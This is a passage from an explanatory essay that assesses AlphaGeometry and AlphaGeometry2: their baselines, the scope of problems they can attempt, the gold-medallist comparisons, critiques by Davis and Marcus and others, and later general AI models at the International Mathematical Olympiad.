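How well the recipes represent simple methods in general is a separate question. Trinh and colleagues gave that baseline enough computing time for roughly 30,000 runs of the engine per problem at the speed Duan and colleagues measured, several times HAGeo's 4,096 attempts. The score of 18 is therefore probably not due to too few attempts. More likely, the recipes produced the wrong points, or the engine could not use the right ones. Trinh and colleagues reported no test of random points on DD+AR, and Duan and colleagues did not connect AlphaGeometry's model to their faster engine. Either experiment would reveal more about the model than the comparisons published so far.

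Another result in the *Nature* paper helps explain why random points do so well. When Trinh and colleagues limited the search to two rounds, and so two added constructions, AlphaGeometry still solved 21 problems. The engine solves 14 of those without help, so seven of the eleven problems that the model contributed need at most two constructions. A fast engine with thousands of attempts has a fair chance of finding a useful pair by chance. Two constructions can be enough even for a problem in the hardest position on the exam, as in HAGeo's proof of Problem 6 of 2008, which adds only two points, both feet of perpendiculars.

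Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) also held the engine constant in *Euclid-Omni*. The engine they built solves 16 of the 30 entries alone. The total rose to 17 when they prompted a general-purpose model, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, to suggest constructions, and to 22 when they used a model they had trained on 100,000 synthetic problems. Training on geometry therefore made a real difference, with a thousandth as many examples as AlphaGeometry used. But Li and colleagues report no result for random points or for rules like HAGeo's on their engine, so the gain of six problems over the engine alone doesn't show whether the trained model would beat those simpler methods.

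Results from the successor system, AlphaGeometry2, do not show how much the language model contributes either. Chervonyi and colleagues report that it solves 84% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original, but they changed the problem language, the engine and the training data at the same time.

On the harder set, trained and hand-written guidance now solve similar numbers of problems. *GenesisGeo* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined a trained model of 2 billion parameters with its own fast engine and solved 29 of the 30 Olympiad entries and 278 of the problems in HAGeo-409. HAGeo solved 263 or 287 of the HAGeo-409 problems, depending on the number of attempts. Zhu and colleagues argue that purely symbolic search can become inefficient as the number of possible constructions grows. That is reasonable in principle, and HAGeo's gains do slow with extra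 attempts, since quadrupling them added only 24 problems. But GenesisGeo's score falls between HAGeo's two, and the systems use different engines and searches, so the comparison does not yet show that a trained model has an advantage over hand-written rules.

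## What the system leaves out and how it was presented

All these scores count plane-geometry problems that people had first translated into a language the program could read. The contest also covers algebra, number theory and combinatorics, so AlphaGeometry can attempt only about one third of an exam paper, by Trinh and Luong's count.

### Problems AlphaGeometry cannot attempt

Within geometry, Trinh and colleagues exclude inequalities and combinatorial problems. Problem 1 of the 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad is a combinatorial problem that AlphaGeometry's language cannot express. In it, a finite set of points is balanced if, for any two of them, some point in the set is equally far from both. Contestants must show that a balanced set of n points exists for every n from 3 upwards. A translation for AlphaGeometry has to name every point in the figure, so it can describe a set of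 five or fifty points, but not a set of n points for arbitrary n.

This exclusion affects the abstract's claim that AlphaGeometry solved "all geometry problems" of the 2000 and 2015 Olympiads. For 2015, that means Problems 3 and 4, but in the Lean discussion Joseph Myers listed Problem 1 of that year among eight examples of genuine combinatorial geometry from past Olympiads. He granted that one could call some of the eight combinatorics with a little geometry in it. The claim is therefore defensible only if "geometry" has the narrower meaning.

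A third limit is the need for translation, which the authors accepted deliberately. They called a complete way of representing geometry a separate and "extremely challenging" research topic and left it to the mathematicians who build formal libraries.

"Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations" also discusses applying the method to other fields. It predicts that two of the four ingredients the method needs, the formal objects and the random sampling, would be difficult in combinatorics. It says the other two, the deduction engine and its traceback procedure, would take deep expertise to build in any field. To show that the method is not limited to geometry, the paper matches a geometry proof line by line with a proof of an inequality, Problem 2 of the 1964 Olympiad.

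Jason Rute, another participant in the Lean discussion, thought the most important question the paper raised was where else the method could work. He arrived at much the same list of requirements and pointed to symbolic integration as a field where a similar approach had already succeeded. A program can write down a function, differentiate it by fixed rules, and then pose the problem of recovering the function from its derivative. The original function corresponds to the auxiliary construction because it is hard to find but easy to check once a model has proposed it.

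### Reactions in January 2024

Gregor Dolinar, the president of the IMO, called the results "stunning and breathtaking", according to *AI at the Olympiad*, a news item from the London Institute, a mathematics research centre. Ngô Bảo Châu, who won the Fields Medal and an IMO gold medal, also used the word "stunning" in Google DeepMind's announcement, but he was not surprised that AI researchers had started with geometry. He compared geometry to chess, with "a rather small number of sensible moves at every step".

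The announcement describes the language model as choosing from infinitely many possible constructions. Both descriptions are true, since infinitely many points are possible but few are worth adding. The later success of HAGeo, which picks at random from a short list of promising points, supports Ngô's comparison.

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist and a three-time IMO gold medallist, was more restrained. He told *Scientific American* that the method sounded plausible and resembled the training of contestants in some ways ("AI Does Math as Well as Math Olympians").

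Three scientists at the London Institute had reservations about AI in research mathematics. Mikhail Burtsev told the *Financial Times* that the "steeper challenge" would be for AI to discover new mathematics that settles an unanswered question. Yang-Hui He said in *New Scientist* that AlphaGeometry would need far more mathematical knowledge and a way to tell when a theorem is provable or interesting. Thomas Fink argued in *The Times* that "advancing mathematics requires a great deal of intuition" and that AI lacks it.

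The *Nature* paper makes no claim about research mathematics, but the announcement invited a comparison with it by citing AI's growing ability "to discover and verify new knowledge". The point He made about interest also applies to AlphaGeometry's training data. The generator sampled figures at random and kept every distinct theorem it could prove, without measuring whether the theorem was worth knowing. Trinh and colleagues noted that these theorems lack the symmetry people tend to prefer, and so cover a wider range of figures. That range probably helps train a model, but it doesn't help a mathematician decide what to prove.

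### The comparison with medallists

The day after publication, Trinh wrote that it was "unfortunate" the press had focused on the paper's chart of human and machine scores instead of its table comparing ten solvers. He added that this was "our own doing".

The abstract, the chart's title and the company's announcement all compared AlphaGeometry with gold medallists, and *Scientific American* put the comparison in its headline. A year later, the magazine reprinted a *Nature* news story as *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math*. That story described the same 2024 system as performing at the level of silver medallists.

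Trinh said he meant the chart to give an intuitive sense of how the program compared with people. Converting human marks made the comparison approximate, but the choice of problems had a larger effect. IMO-AG-30 contains only problems that AlphaGeometry's language can express. For their paper on AlphaGeometry2, Chervonyi and colleagues made a set of 50 entries from the 45 problems they count as IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024. The average gold medallist scores 40.9 on this set, the average silver medallist 33.9 and the average bronze medallist 27.1. AlphaGeometry solves 27, which puts it about level with the average bronze medallist, although it came close to the average gold medallist on IMO-AG-30.

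In a footnote, Chervonyi and colleagues use the same reasoning to discount Sinha and colleagues' claim to gold-medal performance, because it was based on a subset of IMO problems. That subset was IMO-AG-30, on which the *Nature* paper had also compared AlphaGeometry with gold medallists.

The table that Trinh preferred also included a result that the headlines missed. Heather Macbeth pointed out that the existing automated provers, which scored four to ten, already beat any AI results previously reported on IMO problems. In her view, part of the work was "just" assembling the test set and giving those older programs enough computing power.

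### "Without human demonstrations"

The title of the *Nature* paper is accurate in the usual technical sense. In machine learning, a demonstration is an example of a person doing the task, and AlphaGeometry's language model was trained without any. This distinguished it from some other systems. According to Chervonyi and colleagues, TongGeometry's developers used human expertise and existing problem diagrams to guide and filter their training data.

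Human knowledge entered AlphaGeometry through the hand-written deduction rules and the menu of steps the generator uses to build its figures. The menu includes steps such as taking a triangle's centroid or an excentre, points that geometers singled out because they are useful. Trinh and colleagues attribute random sampling's rediscovery of some well-known theorems to these steps.

Junyan Xu suspected in the Lean discussion that existing IMO problems had influenced the design of the generator. The paper gives this some support by describing the figure-building language as "sufficient to describe problems in IMO-AG-30". Some overlap was unavoidable because the test set included only problems that the language could express, but the model was still trained on figures made from the same vocabulary as the test.

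Another participant, Ning DY, compared the points AlphaGeometry added in its published proofs with the menu. The points all seemed to be menu items or direct combinations of them, and Ning asked Trinh whether the team had found any exceptions. Trinh did not answer in the thread.

AlphaGeometry's deduction rules are comparable to the rules of chess, which a chess program needs even if it learns without seeing human games. Giving the system a single step for constructing a centroid, however, passes on a human judgement about which points matter, because a centroid can be constructed from simpler steps. Retraining the model on figures built only from elementary steps would show how much that judgement helps, but Trinh and colleagues report no such test.

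### Whether geometry is unusually hard to formalise

Trinh and colleagues blamed the shortage of machine-readable geometry proofs on "translation difficulties unique to geometry". Myers thought they were exaggerating. He agreed that someone would have to encode a large body of classical geometry, and that few people had worked on this because the subject lies outside undergraduate courses and current research. But he saw no encoding difficulty particular to geometry.

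Later work mostly supports Myers. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. Its developers found it impractical even to state many Olympiad geometry questions, because Lean's library had gaps in areas such as incircles and congruence. These missing definitions are the kind of obstacle Myers described. By 2026, Shen and colleagues had translated 43 IMO geometry problems into Lean, although 14 of their translations were faulty.

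Non-degeneracy conditions, which took up most of Myers's own Lean proof, do seem to burden geometry more than most fields. "Unique" was too strong a word, but a small team that chose Lean in 2023 would have had to do a lot of preparatory work.

### What AlphaGeometry2 added

AlphaGeometry2 removed some of the limits. Chervonyi and colleagues give these figures for the 50 entries:

| | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
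|---|---|---|
| Language can express | 66% | 88% |
| Engine solves alone | 14 | 16 |
| Full system solves | 27 (54%) | 42 (84%) |

The new language can express linear equations between angles or distances, questions that ask for a value, and statements about what happens when a point moves. It also allows three or more conditions to define a point. Macbeth had named five problems missing from IMO-AG-30, and AlphaGeometry2 solves four of them. The fifth, Problem 6 of 2018, is one of two entries that the system tried but failed to solve. The proofs now also include the facts that the engine checks against the drawing, such as that two points differ or that two triangles have the same orientation.

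The system solved 42 problems, against 40.9 for gold medallists. This small lead depends on the full search, in which several language models explore in parallel and share the facts they prove. With a single search, the system solved 38.

The abstract gives the 84% as a share of "all geometry problems" from 25 years of Olympiads, but this result too depends on what counts as geometry. The set of 50 includes three of Myers's eight examples of combinatorial geometry, and AlphaGeometry2 attempted none of those three. Adding the other five as unsolved would lower the rate to 42 out of 55, or 76%, though the medallists' averages would also change.

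### Davis and Marcus on AlphaGeometry2

In February 2025, Davis and Marcus wrote the most detailed published criticism of how Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry2. They mainly argued that IMO problems are a poor sample of geometry. The contest never uses many basic concepts, so a language designed for it leaves them out. They listed six problems that strong high-school students should be able to solve but that could not be expressed in AlphaGeometry2's language. They did not know whether extending the system to cover such problems would mean rebuilding it from scratch.

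An appendix to the AlphaGeometry2 paper lists several pages of rules that the engine would need for inequalities and that the authors did not add. They include the triangle inequality, the elementary fact that two sides of a triangle are together at least as long as the third. The paper names inequalities, non-linear equations and figures with a variable number of points as the remaining obstacles to fully "solve the Euclidean geometry". Davis and Marcus's six problems suggest that there are others.

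They also objected to "gold-medalist" in the paper's title, because contestants have to understand a problem in ordinary language and AlphaGeometry2 received hand-made translations. Chervonyi and colleagues tried translating the problems automatically with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. According to Davis and Marcus, this worked on 30 of the 50 problems, so a fully automatic system could solve at most 60%. The revised preprint gives the number as 33, which raises that limit to 66%. The system later solved the geometry problem of the 2025 Olympiad from its ordinary-language statement in 20 seconds. Automatic translation can therefore work on a new problem, but the 84% in the paper still comes from translations made by people.

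Davis and Marcus also thought the phrase "superhuman creativity" was overstated. The paper reports that its geometry experts and IMO medallists consider many of the solutions to show such creativity, but Davis and Marcus counted only three examples. They agreed that the solutions were ingenious and some apparently new, but they questioned "creative" and saw no reason for "superhuman".

One example is Problem 4 of 2024, which relates the angle at the incentre I between the midpoints of two sides to an angle at P, a point on the circle around triangle ABC. Angle chasing seldom works well when a problem combines midpoints with an incentre, so contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 adds a single point E on the line BI, placed so that angle AEB is a right angle. The circle with diameter AB passes through E and has its centre at L, the midpoint of AB,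 so LA equals LE. Triangle ALE is also similar to triangle IPC, which connects the midpoint to the incentre and to P. Myers gave the solution full marks.

Every contestant knows how to drop a perpendicular, so this example supports "ingenious" better than "superhuman". A stronger example is a problem from the 2009 shortlist, from which the IMO chooses its problems. AlphaGeometry2's developers knew only computational solutions to it or arguments by contradiction, and the system found a synthetic proof with about a dozen added points that few people would think of drawing. But the system tries a very large number of constructions and prints only those that work. Duan and colleagues solved 24 or 25 of the 30 older problems using only randomly added points. A surprising point in a finished proof is therefore weak evidence of creativity on its own.

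The journal version of October 2025 kept both disputed phrases, "gold-medalist" in the title and "superhuman creativity" in the text. It describes four examples.

Davis and Marcus called both AlphaGeometry systems flagship examples of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with hand-written rules. They welcomed the division into specialised modules, which they had long believed future AI would need, but noted that this design left AlphaGeometry2 "nowhere close" to a single general-purpose learning system.

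### General systems since 2025

At the 2024 Olympiad, Google DeepMind still used separate systems for geometry and the other problems. AlphaGeometry2 worked on the geometry problem and AlphaProof on the other five, which experts translated into Lean by hand. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that together they solved four of the six.

A year later, a general Gemini model solved five of the six problems in ordinary language and scored 35 out of 42, a gold-medal mark. An OpenAI model got the same score. In February 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had told *Nature*, in a story that Scientific American reprinted, that AI would soon get full marks. That happened at the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the result for the Chinese company RedNote, also known as Xiaohongshu, and *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto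 en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (ABC Color, 2026) reported a perfect score for a Huawei system as well.

AlphaGeometry's limits of scope are no longer limits of AI in general, because general models now handle all four subjects of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and read the problems as contestants do. Google DeepMind gave its 2025 model a curated collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems, along with general hints on how to approach the IMO. AlphaGeometry, by contrast, was trained only on synthetic theorems to avoid relying on such human material.

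Other systems have also met Burtsev's test of answering an open question. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that OpenAI had solved a Millennium Prize problem with a computer-checked proof. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, which shows that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who was working on the same problem, disputes the credit.

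Researchers could learn little about how soon this would happen from success in geometry because, as Buzzard said in 2025, the problems are hard but the subject is conceptually simple. That simplicity also makes specialised solvers practical, and developers have continued to build them. For the 2025 Olympiad, Harmonic, a company that works on AI for mathematics, used a geometry solver based on AlphaGeometry's design and a separate system that wrote its other proofs in Lean.
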